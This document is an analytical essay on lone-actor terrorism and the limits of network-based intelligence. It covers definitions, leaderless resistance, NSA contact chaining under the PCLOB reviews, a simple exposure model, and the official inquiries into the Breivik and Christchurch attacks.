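# Lone-Actor Terrorism and the Limits of Network-Based Preemption

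## What lone-actor terrorism is and how common it has become

Lone-actor terrorism is ideological violence by a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group, though often with inspiration from one. Older writing uses the term "lone wolf", which white supremacist activists popularized in the United States in the 1990s. Many researchers have since dropped it because it flatters the attacker, and American intelligence officials use "lone offender". Security services worry about people who work alone because they give investigators much less to trace. Members of a conspiracy have to call, meet and pay one another, and since 2001 much of counterterrorism has consisted of tracing those contacts from known suspects to unknown ones.

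### Two definitions and one week in March

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of lone-actor terrorism, and counts of attacks vary with the definition used. Van Buuren's *Patterns of Lone Attackers* contrasts the strict definition that sociologist Ramón Spaaij proposed in 2010 with the looser ones that followed. Spaaij defines a lone wolf as someone who operates individually, does not belong to an organized terrorist group or network, and conceives and directs the attack himself, without direct outside command.

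The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project (CLAT), a European consortium under the Royal United Services Institute in London, drew a wider circle. For its database of 120 European cases from 2000 to 2014, Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, set six conditions:

- Someone must have planned, threatened or carried out violence.
- The perpetrators may number one, two or three.
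- Nobody else gave direct support in planning, preparing or executing the attack.
- No group or other individual directed the decision to act.
- The motive was not purely personal material gain.
- The attack was aimed at an audience beyond its immediate victims.

The researchers required positive evidence on every point and left out any case where the number of attackers was in doubt. They kept the definition broad so that later users could discard categories once the evidence justified it.

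Besides including pairs and trios, CLAT's definition differs from Spaaij's on group membership. Spaaij excludes anyone who belongs to an organized group, whereas CLAT's conditions concern only whether a group directed or supported the attack, so a member who plotted without the group's involvement could qualify. Spaaij also wrote of attacks carried out, while the CLAT researchers included plots that were never carried out. Van Buuren reasonably complains that such differences make it hard to pool data or compare studies.

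According to the Department of Justice, Emir Balat and Ibrahim Kayumi tried to detonate two explosive devices near Gracie Mansion, the New York mayor's residence, during a protest on 7 March 2026. Prosecutors called the attack inspired by ISIS (the Islamic State), and the department reported that both men told police they were aligned with the group. AP's *US Faces Elevated Terrorism Threats against Backdrop of Iran War* (2026) describes two more attacks that week, both on 12 March. A man rammed his vehicle into Temple Israel, a synagogue near Detroit. At Old Dominion University in Virginia, a man who had served a prison sentence for a terrorism offense opened fire in a classroom, and students killed him.

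Under Spaaij's definition, the week had at most two lone-actor attacks, because Balat and Kayumi were a pair. Under CLAT's, it could have had three, if the evidence shows that nobody in ISIS directed or helped them. Spaaij's stricter definition is more useful for judging what contact tracing can find, because two plotters have to communicate with each other and investigators can intercept their communication.

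### From directed to solitary

An attacker who was alone during the attack may still have had support from others. Van Buuren prefers to think of a continuum of ties between individuals and the groups or milieus around them, and recent cases fall all along it.

Directed attacks are at one end of the spectrum. ISIS organized the coordinated attacks in and around Paris in November 2015, which killed 130 people. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the EU's police agency, describes a smaller example. A man in Germany joined ISIS's Khorasan branch, which operates in South and Central Asia, and was assigned to carry out an attack in Europe. He and a second man planned to shoot police officers and others in Stockholm and traveled to Czechia in September 2023 to buy guns. They failed to get any, and a German court sentenced the first man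 in February 2025.

Remote guidance is a looser arrangement in which an organizer abroad recruits and coaches someone online whom he may never meet. Some researchers distinguish attackers who receive only instructions from those who also receive practical help. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges in its Annual Threat Assessment that al-Qaeda and ISIS plotters who want to strike the United States now focus more on recruiting people already there, probably because of military pressure on the groups' training and stricter border controls and vetting. Remotely guided attackers can look like loners at first, and investigators sometimes find the handler only after a long investigation.

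An inspired attacker takes his ideology, and perhaps his method, from propaganda and acts without orders. On 25 July 2026 a man drove a van into a crowd near the closing events of Berlin's Pride celebrations, killing a woman and injuring at least 29 other people. The Media Line's *Berlin Pride Attack Exposes Europe’s Changing Terrorism Threat* (2026) identifies the suspect as 21-year-old Abdul Ballout, whom police killed the next day. Investigators recovered a video in which a masked man, whom they believe to be Ballout, pledged allegiance to ISIS. They have disclosed no sign that ISIS directed or coordinated the attack. But Ballout had set out for Syria in 2025, allegedly to join ISIS, and a court had convicted him in May 2026.

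Few lone actors are entirely solitary. Europol's clearest case is a man in Austria who killed a 14-year-old boy and injured several other people with a knife on 15 February 2025. He had quickly radicalized himself online, without influence or guidance from anyone else. Even he pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, so his ideas still linked him to a wider movement.

Officials can disagree about how to classify a case. After the Temple Israel attack, the FBI concluded that Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and militant group, had inspired the attacker, Ayman Ghazali, while the federal prosecutor, Jerome Gorgon, said Ghazali had acted under Hezbollah's "direction and control." Both statements appear in JNS's *Michigan synagogue attack “a Hezbollah-inspired act of terrorism,” FBI says* (2026). The preparations described in Michigan Public's *FBI* (2026) fit the FBI's account. Ghazali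 watched and shared pro-Hezbollah material, then bought a rifle and searched for large gatherings of Israelis after Israeli forces killed his brothers. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that he had family ties to a Hezbollah leader, but those ties do not establish that the group ordered or helped with the attack. Ghazali would drop out of both Spaaij's and CLAT's counts if Gorgon is right, but would probably stay in both if the FBI's narrower wording is right.

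### Leaderless resistance

Some movements have recommended this way of working as a strategy. Ulius Amoss, a former American intelligence officer, developed the idea of leaderless resistance in the early 1950s to protect CIA-supported cells in Eastern Europe from Soviet penetration. Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member, revived it for the American far right in a 1983 essay, which he republished in 1992.

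Beam wanted small cells that shared a cause but did not communicate with one another, so that an informer could betray only his own cell. In a pyramid-shaped organization, every member knows somebody above or below him, so police who turn or capture one man can work their way along the chain of command. With Beam's cells, police have no headquarters to raid and no links to follow from one arrest to the next.

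Coordination then has to come from public speech. Writers and figureheads name the enemy and the kind of target, and followers decide whether to act, without needing to report back. Two white supremacists, Tom Metzger and Alex Curtis, took the idea further in the 1990s by favoring individuals over cells. Curtis argued that formal membership and meetings invited infiltration, and he wanted a propaganda wing that would encourage attackers but stay separate from them.

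The arrangement has drawbacks. Nobody trains the attacker, pays for his weapons or times his attack to coincide with another, and most lone attacks of the twentieth century achieved little. Beam's argument also covers only the links between cells. Each cell still has to obtain weapons, and its members may talk to people outside it.

Jihadist groups came to a similar position later, partly because of defeats. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, they turned to propaganda and to inspiring or enabling people in the West because setbacks had reduced their capacity for large, complex attacks. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen used its magazine *Inspire* to urge sympathizers to attack on their own where they lived, and it still publishes guides for lone attackers under that name. A June 2025 guide presents the gunman in an attack in Washington the previous month as a model, although he was not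 a jihadist.

ISIS has gone furthest in hiding its links to the attackers it inspires. According to Europol, the group avoided claiming responsibility for attacks by inspired supporters in 2025 and advised them against recording and sending videos of allegiance. Europol attributes this to publicity, since ISIS could take broad credit for inciting violence without claiming each incident. Whatever its purpose, the advice also removes a contact with the group that intelligence services could notice. In December 2025, after the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, ISIS used its weekly newsletter to mock Western governments for looking for its organization and leadership.

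### What the current figures count

Published totals often appear in discussions of lone attackers although they cover much more. The table sorts the main recent ones.

| Figure | Source | Lone actors only? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 attacks in the EU in 2025: 22 completed, 20 foiled, 3 failed | Europol | No: all terrorism |
| 486 arrests for terrorism-related offenses in the EU in 2025 | Europol | No: all terrorism, including propaganda and financing |
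| 12 of the 22 completed EU attacks | Europol | Yes |
| All 9 completed jihadist attacks in the EU | Europol | Yes |
| At least 3 Islamist attacks and 15 disrupted plotters in the United States in 2025 | Gabbard | No: all Islamist cases |
| 3 attacks in the United States, 7 to 12 March 2026 | AP | No: one had two attackers |

The arrest total is the least informative figure about lone actors. European police arrested 347 people for jihadist offenses, but suspected fewer than a fifth of them of preparing an attack (53) or committing one (11). Another 91 were suspected of spreading propaganda and 73 of belonging to a terrorist group.

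Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks but caused a much larger share of the harm. Nine jihadist attackers, all men acting alone, killed five of the six people who died in terrorist attacks in the EU that year and injured 81. Eight of them used knives and the ninth used his car. Of the ten attacks not carried out by lone actors, at least eight must have been left-wing or anarchist, a category that caused no casualties and mainly targeted buildings and vehicles.

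These numbers count only completed attacks, the ones police failed to stop, so they may not reflect who plots. Daniele Garofalo, a specialist on jihadism, told The Media Line he believes that European services intercept a significant part of the threat before it materializes. According to the same article, complex operations need communications, money and personnel, all of which raise the odds of detection. If groups get caught more often, lone actors will make up a larger share of completed attacks than of all plots. Europol describes attacks and plots together more loosely, saying that most involved "lone actors or small, self-initiated cells". Because that phrase includes pairs and small groups, it doesn't provide a figure for lone actors alone.

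The totals also do not show a simple rise. EU states reported 58 attacks in 2024 and 45 in 2025, while arrests rose from 449 to 486. The number of jihadist attacks stayed at 24, but nine were completed in 2025, up from six the year before. That increase is real, but so small that a difference of a few knife attacks would reverse it.

In its 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community judges an attack by a U.S.-based lone offender to be the most likely terrorist scenario in the country. Its examples are the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, in which 15 people died, and the attack on a pro-Israel gathering in Boulder, Colorado, that June. The 2025 assessment included a similar warning about individuals and small groups, as Fox News (2026) noted. The terrorism section of the 2026 assessment covers Islamist and Iranian-aligned violence, so its ranking does not show how jihadist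 lone offenders compare with right-wing ones.

According to Gabbard's figures for 2025, roughly half of the disrupted plotters had some online contact with Islamist terrorists, so not all of them were isolated Americans reading propaganda. Online contact is far less than directing a plot, but it meant that investigators had at least one other person to watch.

### Preemption and hardening

Defenders can respond in two broad ways, preemption and target hardening. Preemption means stopping an attack before it begins by finding and disrupting the people planning it. Belgian police did this in September 2025, when two young men's internet searches on making explosives led to their detection. Target hardening means making an attack more difficult or less damaging, whoever attempts it. The guards at Temple Israel opened fire on Ghazali without needing to know his name or politics. Hardening works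 against unknown attackers, but it protects only the places that have it, and jihadist attackers in Europe in 2025 mostly struck random people in public places. Preemption can protect every target at once if someone identifies the attacker in time. The American government overhauled its intelligence agencies for preemption after an organization attacked the country on September 11, 2001.

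## How intelligence services map a terrorist network

Network mapping means tracing contacts from known members of an organization to unknown ones. Detectives have long done this with address books and telephone bills. After September 11, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, tried it with the call records of much of the country.

The fullest public account of that effort is PCLOB (2014), a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that weighs counterterrorism programs against their harm to privacy. Board members could read classified files on the telephone program, and the report describes the NSA's procedure and its results.

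### From a seed to a list of suspects

Every search starts from a seed, which is a suspect, phone number or account that the service already knows about. The seed has to come from other intelligence work, such as an informant's report or a captured computer.

The service then needs grounds for suspicion. Under the telephone program, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's orders. In PCLOB's example, one intelligence report indicates that a man has emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, another supplies a phone number he probably uses, and the two together are enough. Officials could not approve an American's number solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a rally or a mosque, but they could count such activity alongside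 other evidence. An approval lasted a year, or six months if the number seemed to belong to an American.

Once an official had approved the seed, an analyst could collect its contacts. The records listed the two numbers on each call and the call's date, time and length. They did not include names or anything said on the call, although the government could get a subscriber's name by other means, such as a subpoena to the phone company.

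The analyst next extended the search by hops, each one a step of contact further from the seed. NSA analysts called this contact chaining. Suppose a suspect, A, regularly phones B, and nothing about their calls looks odd. An investigator working one person at a time would have no reason to look into B and might never ask for B's records. But if B also phones C, whom the agency is already watching, the second hop shows that B connects two suspects and deserves attention.

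Such a search turns up far more people than anyone can investigate, so analysts have to rank them. NSA technicians could first delete "high volume" numbers, which connect people who have nothing to do with one another. Analysts then looked at how the remaining contacts related to each other. In another of PCLOB's examples, A often phones D, E and F. E and F also phone each other, always around the time one of them speaks to A, while D has no apparent connection with A's other contacts. Investigators would start with E and F and leave D for later.

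Finally, the NSA passed its leads to the FBI and other agencies, whose officers could watch a suspect, recruit an informant near him or arrest him. Watching a suspect can take many agents. In September 2009 the NSA intercepted urgent emails asking an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI traced them to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver and planned to bomb the New York subway, and within days more than 100 agents from its Denver office were working on the case. Using informants is also risky, because they may warn the suspect. Agents showed Zazi's photograph to a New York imam whom the government had allegedly used as an informant before, and the imam phoned Zazi and told him about their questions. Zazi gave up the plot and flew home, where the FBI arrested him a week later.

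### How quickly the numbers grow

In PCLOB's example, every phone number has 75 contacts that the search has not already found. The first hop adds 75 phone numbers, the second adds 75 × 75, or 5,625, and the third adds 75 × 5,625, or about 422,000. If each phone number has *k* new contacts, the *n*th hop adds *k*ⁿ phone numbers.

These figures count some people more than once. A suspect's friends tend to know one another, so the second hop will include many people from the first, and the true total will be smaller. A single phone number with thousands of contacts, such as a busy taxi company's, raises the total.

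Suppose a plot has ten members besides the initial suspect. If all ten are among his 75 direct contacts, investigators have a short list and a good chance of finding them. If they are scattered across the third hop, only about one number in 42,000 belongs to a plotter, and the rest belong to people who merely know someone who knows someone who knows the suspect. Searching three hops will include more of the plot than searching one, but being on the list is then almost no evidence against anyone, so investigators have to rely on how the numbers are ranked.

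The NSA nevertheless kept what it found. From 2012, court orders allowed it to search the database automatically for every approved seed, out to three hops, and to put the results in a separate repository called the corporate store. Analysts could search that store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody had approved as suspicious, so the rule requiring suspicion before each search gave little protection to people whose records were already there. The agency queried about 300 seeds in 2012, and PCLOB calculated that a year of searches on that scale would bring in records involving more than 120 million telephone numbers. That estimate again assumes no overlap between different seeds' contacts, so the real store was probably smaller.

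PCLOB recommended cutting the limit from three hops to two. In its own example, that would remove almost 99 percent of the numbers.

### The September 11 hijackers

The 19 hijackers of September 11 were close to an ideal case for network mapping. They lived and traveled together, and the government had two good suspects to start from more than a year and a half before the attacks. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) centers on this case. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer who built systems for matching identities across databases, and Jim Harper worked on privacy policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

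In January 2000, surveillance of a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur picked up Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. The CIA learned in March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but did not tell the FBI or the State Department. Al-Mihdhar's name came up in January 2001, during the investigation of the bombing of the American destroyer USS *Cole*, and the CIA again failed to pass it on. Al-Mihdhar, who had left the United States in June 2000, returned on a new visa in July 2001. In late August, an FBI analyst understood what the two men's visits might mean. The bureau gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to open a case.

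Both men lived openly, using their real names to get California driver's licenses and open bank accounts, and the San Diego telephone directory listed al-Hazmi's address. Jonas and Harper argue that a private detective with a subscription to a public-records service might have found them easily.

Five more hijackers were one hop from the original two suspects. Nawaf al-Hazmi booked his flight with the same Visa card and New Jersey address as Salem al-Hazmi. Both men and al-Mihdhar stayed in a Maryland hotel room with Hani Hanjour and Majed Moqed. Ahmed al-Nami applied for a Florida identity card using an address that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Saeed al-Ghamdi had also used.

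Another cluster surrounded Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers. Abdulaziz al-Omari bought his ticket with the same card and address as Atta and used Atta's frequent-flyer number. His reservation also listed the same phone number that Atta, Wail al-Shehri and Waleed al-Shehri had given. Jonas and Harper do not connect this cluster to the first in their examples, but they say that more links existed. Valdis Krebs, a consultant who studies social networks, drew a fuller map from press reports after the attacks. On his map, every hijacker was within two steps of al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, and Atta stood out as the leader.

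But Krebs, Jonas and Harper reconstructed the network after the attacks, when they had a complete list of the hijackers and could look for whatever connected them. An investigator in August 2001 would also have found landlords, neighbors, classmates and previous tenants, with no way to tell the hijackers from the rest. Some of the best links, such as a credit card shared to buy plane tickets, did not exist until late in the plot. Jonas and Harper concede that it would be "Monday morning quarterbacking" to claim that a proper investigation would have caught all 19. Their smaller claim, which the 9/11 Commission also made, is that detaining some of the men might have derailed the plan. That seems right, and detaining them depended mostly on the CIA and FBI acting on two names they already had.

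Jonas and Harper use this history to distinguish subject-based analysis, which follows links from a known person or thing to others, from pattern-based analysis, which begins without a suspect and searches large sets of data for statistical signs of terrorism. They recommend following known suspects and reject the search for patterns, chiefly because it would flag huge numbers of innocent people. Network mapping is subject-based. The NSA said that it ran no pattern-based searches on its telephone records and that every query began with a specific number or other search term. The distinction was somewhat less clear in the corporate store, where analysts could apply other techniques to the results of earlier searches.

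### A nationwide test

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority. From May 2006 it did so under court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks. Certain telephone companies had to hand over nearly all their calling records every day, and the agency could keep them for five years.

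Investigators could already get a suspect's records with a subpoena or a national security letter, a demand the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. Bulk collection was supposed to be faster and more complete. An approved search took almost no time, while a request to a phone company could take days or longer. Federal rules required companies to keep billing records for only 18 months, so the NSA's copies often went back further. An ordinary request also usually produced only the first hop, from a single company.

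Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the press in June 2013. Intelligence agencies responded by listing 54 counterterrorism cases to which this program or a separate one for intercepting foreigners' communications had contributed. Twelve of the cases involved the telephone records. PCLOB examined all twelve, using classified material, and sorted them by how the records had helped. Some cases fell into more than one category.

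| What the telephone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
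| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

PCLOB found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had concretely changed the outcome. Where the records did add details, the FBI had nearly always found the same information independently.

The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that his phone was indirectly connected to a number in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab, a Somali terrorist group. Analysts trace hops to find connections like this. The FBI reopened an old investigation of Moalin, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the group. None of them was charged with planning an attack. PCLOB thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had already turned up in other open investigations.

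PCLOB's evidence counts heavily against collecting a nation's calling records in advance, but hardly at all against tracing the contacts of a known suspect. Zazi's plot was one of the twelve cases, and the NSA found him by monitoring who wrote to a known courier. In another case, surveillance of an extremist in Yemen led the NSA to a contact in Kansas City, Khalid Ouazzani, through whom the FBI found other people in the early stages of planning to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. Both times, network mapping succeeded by starting with a seed abroad and finding a plotter one hop away, and investigators did not need everyone's calling records to find the plot. They used the bulk database later, and in Zazi's case its only concrete product was a phone number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

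Defenders of the bulk program often pointed to al-Mihdhar. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was making them from San Diego. A database of American calls would have shown the San Diego number. PCLOB replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies for records of any calls to or from it. The CIA had also known since early 2000 that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, but had not put him on a watchlist.

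Some officials compared the program to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if nothing has happened yet. This argument has some merit, because serious plots against the United States are rare and a tool could easily go seven years without encountering the kind it was built to detect. But such plots did occur while the program was running, and it gave no advance notice of Zazi's plot, the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bombing in Times Square.

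The Board was divided over parts of the report. Its chairman, David Medine, told the House Judiciary Committee that all five members supported ten of the twelve recommendations (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed with the other two recommendations and with parts of the analysis. Two later members, Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze, point out that the Board had split three to two on key findings about the program's value (*Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*).

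### Two hops instead of three

Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. Under the new system, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on reasonable suspicion about a specific number or other search term. It could then obtain records out to two hops.

The new program still covered a great many people. In 2018 the government obtained 14 such orders and received 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, concerning more than 19 million different phone numbers. Adam Klein, by then the Board's chairman, gives these figures in a statement in PCLOB's 2020 report on the program and thinks it reasonable to assume that most of the numbers were second-hop contacts. That is almost 1.4 million numbers per order, whereas two hops would produce only 5,700 if each number had 75 contacts. Some numbers evidently have far more than 75 contacts,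 and a few of those at the first hop are enough to make the second hop enormous.

The program produced little for the money. It cost more than $100 million over its three years of operation, according to a statement by two other members in PCLOB's report. It led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one of those two and took no further action, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation because of the other. Errors in the data also kept recurring despite the NSA's attempts to fix them. The NSA had stopped using the program by the time the Board reported, and Congress let its legal authority lapse in March 2020.

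Even so, several members defended the underlying method. Bamzai and Nitze argued that the analysis of calling records and similar data, including contact chaining over several hops, can "add significant intelligence value to national security investigations." Klein agreed, and thought it might become more important as encryption hides what people say. He doubted the value of telephone records in particular, because terrorist groups had moved to newer and more secure ways of communicating. This position is reasonable and fits the earlier cases, in which monitored emails and internet traffic revealed the plots, but the public evidence for it is thin. The Zazi and Ouazzani cases show the value of a first hop from a well-chosen seed, and Moalin's is the only one of the twelve in which a more distant connection arguably identified somebody new.

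### What the method needs

Network mapping has to start from a seed, someone already under suspicion. The NSA found Zazi because it was already watching the courier he wrote to. If he had written to someone unknown to the agency, a database of everyone's contacts would not have shown analysts where to start. The quality of the seed also matters, because suspicion of everyone the search finds rests on the initial judgment about the seed.

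The seed must also have links to the people the service wants to find. Organizations usually create these links, which need not be conversations. Several of the September 11 hijackers could have been connected through a shared address, credit card or hotel room, even if they had never phoned each other.

The service also has to be able to observe those links. The NSA heard al-Mihdhar's calls to the safe house in Yemen but missed the link to San Diego because it did not have the number he was calling from. Plotters who switch from the telephone to an encrypted service may drop out of telephone records while remaining in close contact. Two men who meet only in person leave no calling record, although a surveillance team already following one of them will see the other.

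## What a plotter working alone removes from view

A person who plots alone has no accomplices for a network search to find. Hallgarth (2017), an agent in the U.S. Coast Guard's counterintelligence service, writes in *A Framework for Violence* that lone actors leave no network to infiltrate, no communications to intercept and "no weapons to trace." He is mostly right about the network and the communications but wrong about the weapons, because somebody working alone still has to buy or make one, and a seller or a customs officer may notice.

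### A simple model of exposure

A small model can separate what a lone plotter hides from what he leaves in view. The model is only an illustration, and its probabilities are round guesses.

Suppose a plot has *L* links between its members and needs *m* preparatory steps, such as buying a weapon or visiting the target. The authorities notice each link with probability *q* and each step with probability *r*. Every chance is independent of the others, and one discovery is enough to uncover the plot. The probability that the plot stays hidden is then

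(1 − *q*)ᴸ × (1 − *r*)ᵐ

The table uses *q* = 0.05, *r* = 0.03 and ten steps.

| Plot | Links | Stays hidden, counting links only | Stays hidden, counting links and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 100% | 74% |
| Five people, four of whom deal only with an organizer | 4 | 81% | 60% |
| Five people who all deal with one another | 10 | 60% | 44% |

Groups become easier to find as they grow, and how quickly depends on which members deal with one another. Ten people who all deal with one another have 45 links and, counting only the risk from those links, stay hidden 10 percent of the time. If nine of them deal only with the tenth, they stay hidden 63 percent of the time. Clandestine groups therefore have good reason to keep their members apart, as Louis Beam wanted to do with his cells.

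A plotter who works alone has no links to other plotters for the authorities to detect, but they can still detect the steps he takes. They find the lone plotter in the table about a quarter of the time, and his chance of staying hidden depends heavily on the number of steps. He stays hidden 91 percent of the time with three steps but only 60 percent with 17, which is no better than the organizer's group of five with its ten steps. So a plotter who takes on extra work because he has nobody to help him can lose all the secrecy he gained by working alone.

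In practice, the chances of discovering each link are not independent. If all four of the organizer's links run through one chat group, investigators who can read one conversation can read them all, and the plot stays hidden 95 percent of the time instead of 81 percent. Similarly, people tend to be consistently cautious or consistently careless, so more plots survive than the formula implies for the same average risk. A message to somebody the police already watch is also far riskier than one between two unknown people. Najibullah Zazi, for example, was detected after he emailed an al-Qaeda courier. A lone actor who contacts a single known extremist may therefore take on much of the risk of belonging to a group.

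The assumption that one discovery is enough to expose a plot may be worse. An official who sees one odd purchase or medical record will rarely conclude that somebody is planning an attack. If officials must notice two steps before they suspect a plot, the lone plotter in the table stays hidden 97 percent of the time.

### What the record of foiled plots shows

The CLAT database allows a rough test of the model. Ellis and colleagues identified 98 European plots by individuals, pairs and trios, and recorded which ones led to an attack. Sixty of the 79 plots by individuals led to an attack (76 percent), as did 6 of the 12 by pairs (50 percent) and 6 of the 7 by trios (86 percent).

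If exposure rises with the number of links, individuals should reach the point of attack most often and trios least often. Pairs did so less often than individuals, but trios did so more often than either. Pairs and trios together launched attacks in 12 of 19 plots, or 63 percent. That fits the model, but three more attacks by pairs would have put the combined rate above that of individuals. The numbers are too small to be conclusive. They also include no larger or centrally directed groups, so they cannot show how one person compares with an organization, which is the comparison that matters most to intelligence services. Plots can also fail without police intervention, because the plotter loses his nerve or his equipment does not work.

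The data better support the part of the model about preparatory steps. Ellis and colleagues found that 92 percent of plots with knives or similar weapons led to an attack, as did every plot they identified that used only firearms, compared with 45 percent of plots with explosives. They suggest that plotters have trouble acquiring and making explosives unnoticed, while an attack with a gun or knife takes less planning and gives the police fewer chances to step in. Skill may matter too. The authorities prevented 18 percent of attacks by plotters with military training or experience, compared with 36 percent for those without. Trained people may be better at avoiding detection, though the researchers stress that they cannot establish the cause.

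These percentages all leave out plots that nobody discovered. A lone plotter who gives up and throws away his notes will not appear in any database, but when a pair give up, two people know about the plan and either may mention it. Ellis and colleagues add that the authorities may disrupt some plots early without publicity. Both gaps make launch rates look higher than they are, and abandoned plots probably distort the rate for individuals most. Nobody knows how many individuals plan attacks and drop them undetected, but 30 more such cases would lower the launch rate for individuals from 76 to 55 percent, below the rate for pairs and trios combined.

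Detection also depends on whom the authorities are looking for. Ellis and colleagues found that 40 percent of right-wing extremists came to light partly by chance, excluding those whom the authorities identified during or just after an incident. Police discovered one man's bomb-making when they searched his home for indecent images of children. Among religiously inspired plotters, intelligence work led to 88 percent of interventions. The researchers suspect that European services were better prepared to find jihadists. But 75 percent of religiously inspired plots led to an attack, against 55 percent of right-wing ones, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It fits better with the two deadliest cases that official inquiries have examined closely, both involving right-wing extremists in countries whose security services were concentrating on Islamist terrorism.

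### Breivik and the customs list

On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway by bombing government offices in Oslo and then shooting people at a Labour Party youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had prepared alone, but the Police Security Service (PST), Norway's domestic intelligence agency, had received a report about one of his purchases.

Routine customs checks and Global Shield, an international project for monitoring trade in bomb-making materials, drew attention to Breivik's first delivery of chemicals from a Polish supplier and the related foreign currency payments, according to NewsInEnglish.no (2011). Customs officials sent his name to PST on a list with more than 60 others, the Associated Press reported in CP24's *Norwegian killer was flagged in bomb operation*. PST did not pursue the information. A customs official told the Associated Press that the list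 was sent in March 2011, but PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), an internal review, refers to a report of 3 December. That date agrees with the official inquiry's finding, as Taipei Times (2012) described it, that PST had the information seven months before the attacks.

The service said afterward that the purchase was legal and that it had too little information to investigate. According to SBS, it also said it had checked the names against other intelligence and found "absolutely nothing" on Breivik. A check like that was almost certain to find nothing on a man with no links to a known group.

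PST also argued that it had no right to put people on its register "just like that," but the government's inquiry disagreed. The 22 July Commission's *Introduction with conclusions* says that PST's rules did allow it to register the tip about Breivik's purchases, and that Norway's choices about privacy did not decide the outcome. PST's internal reviewers noted that officers could keep unverified information for up to four months while they worked out whether it was relevant. In a staff survey, however, some officers thought the threshold for registering a person was higher than it was, and they worried about criticism from oversight bodies. Those bodies looked for people whom PST had wrongly registered, but nobody checked whether it was registering too few.

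From 2007 to 2011, the Norwegian Police Security Service (PST) judged that right-wing and left-wing extremists posed no serious threat to Norwegian society, although in 2011 it warned of a possible increase in right-wing extremism. In its instructions, the Justice Ministry ranked domestic extremism below counterterrorism, which mainly meant countering Islamist extremism.

The 22 July Commission concluded that PST could have become aware of Breivik with better working methods and a broader focus, but found no grounds for saying that it "could and should have averted the attacks." This seems fair. Officers could have looked into everyone on a list of 60 names, which is shorter than the list of 75 first-hop contacts in PCLOB's example. But they would have started with a lawful purchase by a man who, as PST put it, lived within the law, and it is hard to know what a visit or a phone call would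 have added. More purchase records might have helped, since repeated orders would have been harder to dismiss than one. Four other packages from the same supplier went undiscovered, and a report on Global Shield cited by NewsInEnglish.no suggests that customs and police could have found and tracked them with better cooperation.

### Christchurch and detection "except by chance"

On 15 March 2019, Brenton Tarrant, an Australian white supremacist, murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The government appointed a Royal Commission, the country's most serious form of public inquiry, partly to establish whether public agencies had missed information that should have alerted them.

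The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Executive summary* describes a man who left agencies little to detect. Tarrant arrived in August 2017, moved to the southern city of Dunedin within days and devoted himself largely to preparing the attack. He had no close friends and could pay for everything himself. The commissioners sent detailed questions to 217 agencies and found that ten held information about him. Only one item referred to the attack, an email he sent to the Parliamentary Service, politicians and journalists eight minutes before it began.

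The other information was fragmentary. Officials had separate records of protective plates that he had imported, his use of steroids, an injury from a firearm and his gun license. In the model's terms, Tarrant exposed several steps, but to different offices, and the counterterrorism agencies had no system for collecting medical or licensing records and putting them together. The Royal Commission of Inquiry considered three ways in which he might still have come to their attention:

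- Somebody could have reported comments that he made under the name Barry Harry Tarry on a far-right group's private Facebook page. The comments mentioned his gym, where another member knew him as "Barry." Officers who asked there would probably have identified him, and a routine check would then have turned up his gun license.
- A member of the public could have called the police. People at his rifle club noticed his unusual way of shooting, and a witness saw a drone over one of the mosques two months before the attack and made a note of it, but did not report it.
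- The government could have combined its own records on a much larger scale. The commissioners doubted whether New Zealanders would accept that, since most of the data would concern people of no intelligence interest.

None of these would reliably have exposed Tarrant. Counterterrorism professionals told the commissioners that the Facebook comments were unremarkable by the standards of such pages, and some doubted that it would have been proportionate to reveal private comments to people at a gym. The commissioners thought reports from the public would have offered the best chance of detecting him. They concluded that given his caution, the law and the agencies' limited capacity, there was "no plausible way he could have been detected except by chance." They criticized the agencies for concentrating on Islamist extremism without assessing other threats, but did not think this was why Tarrant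 escaped notice.

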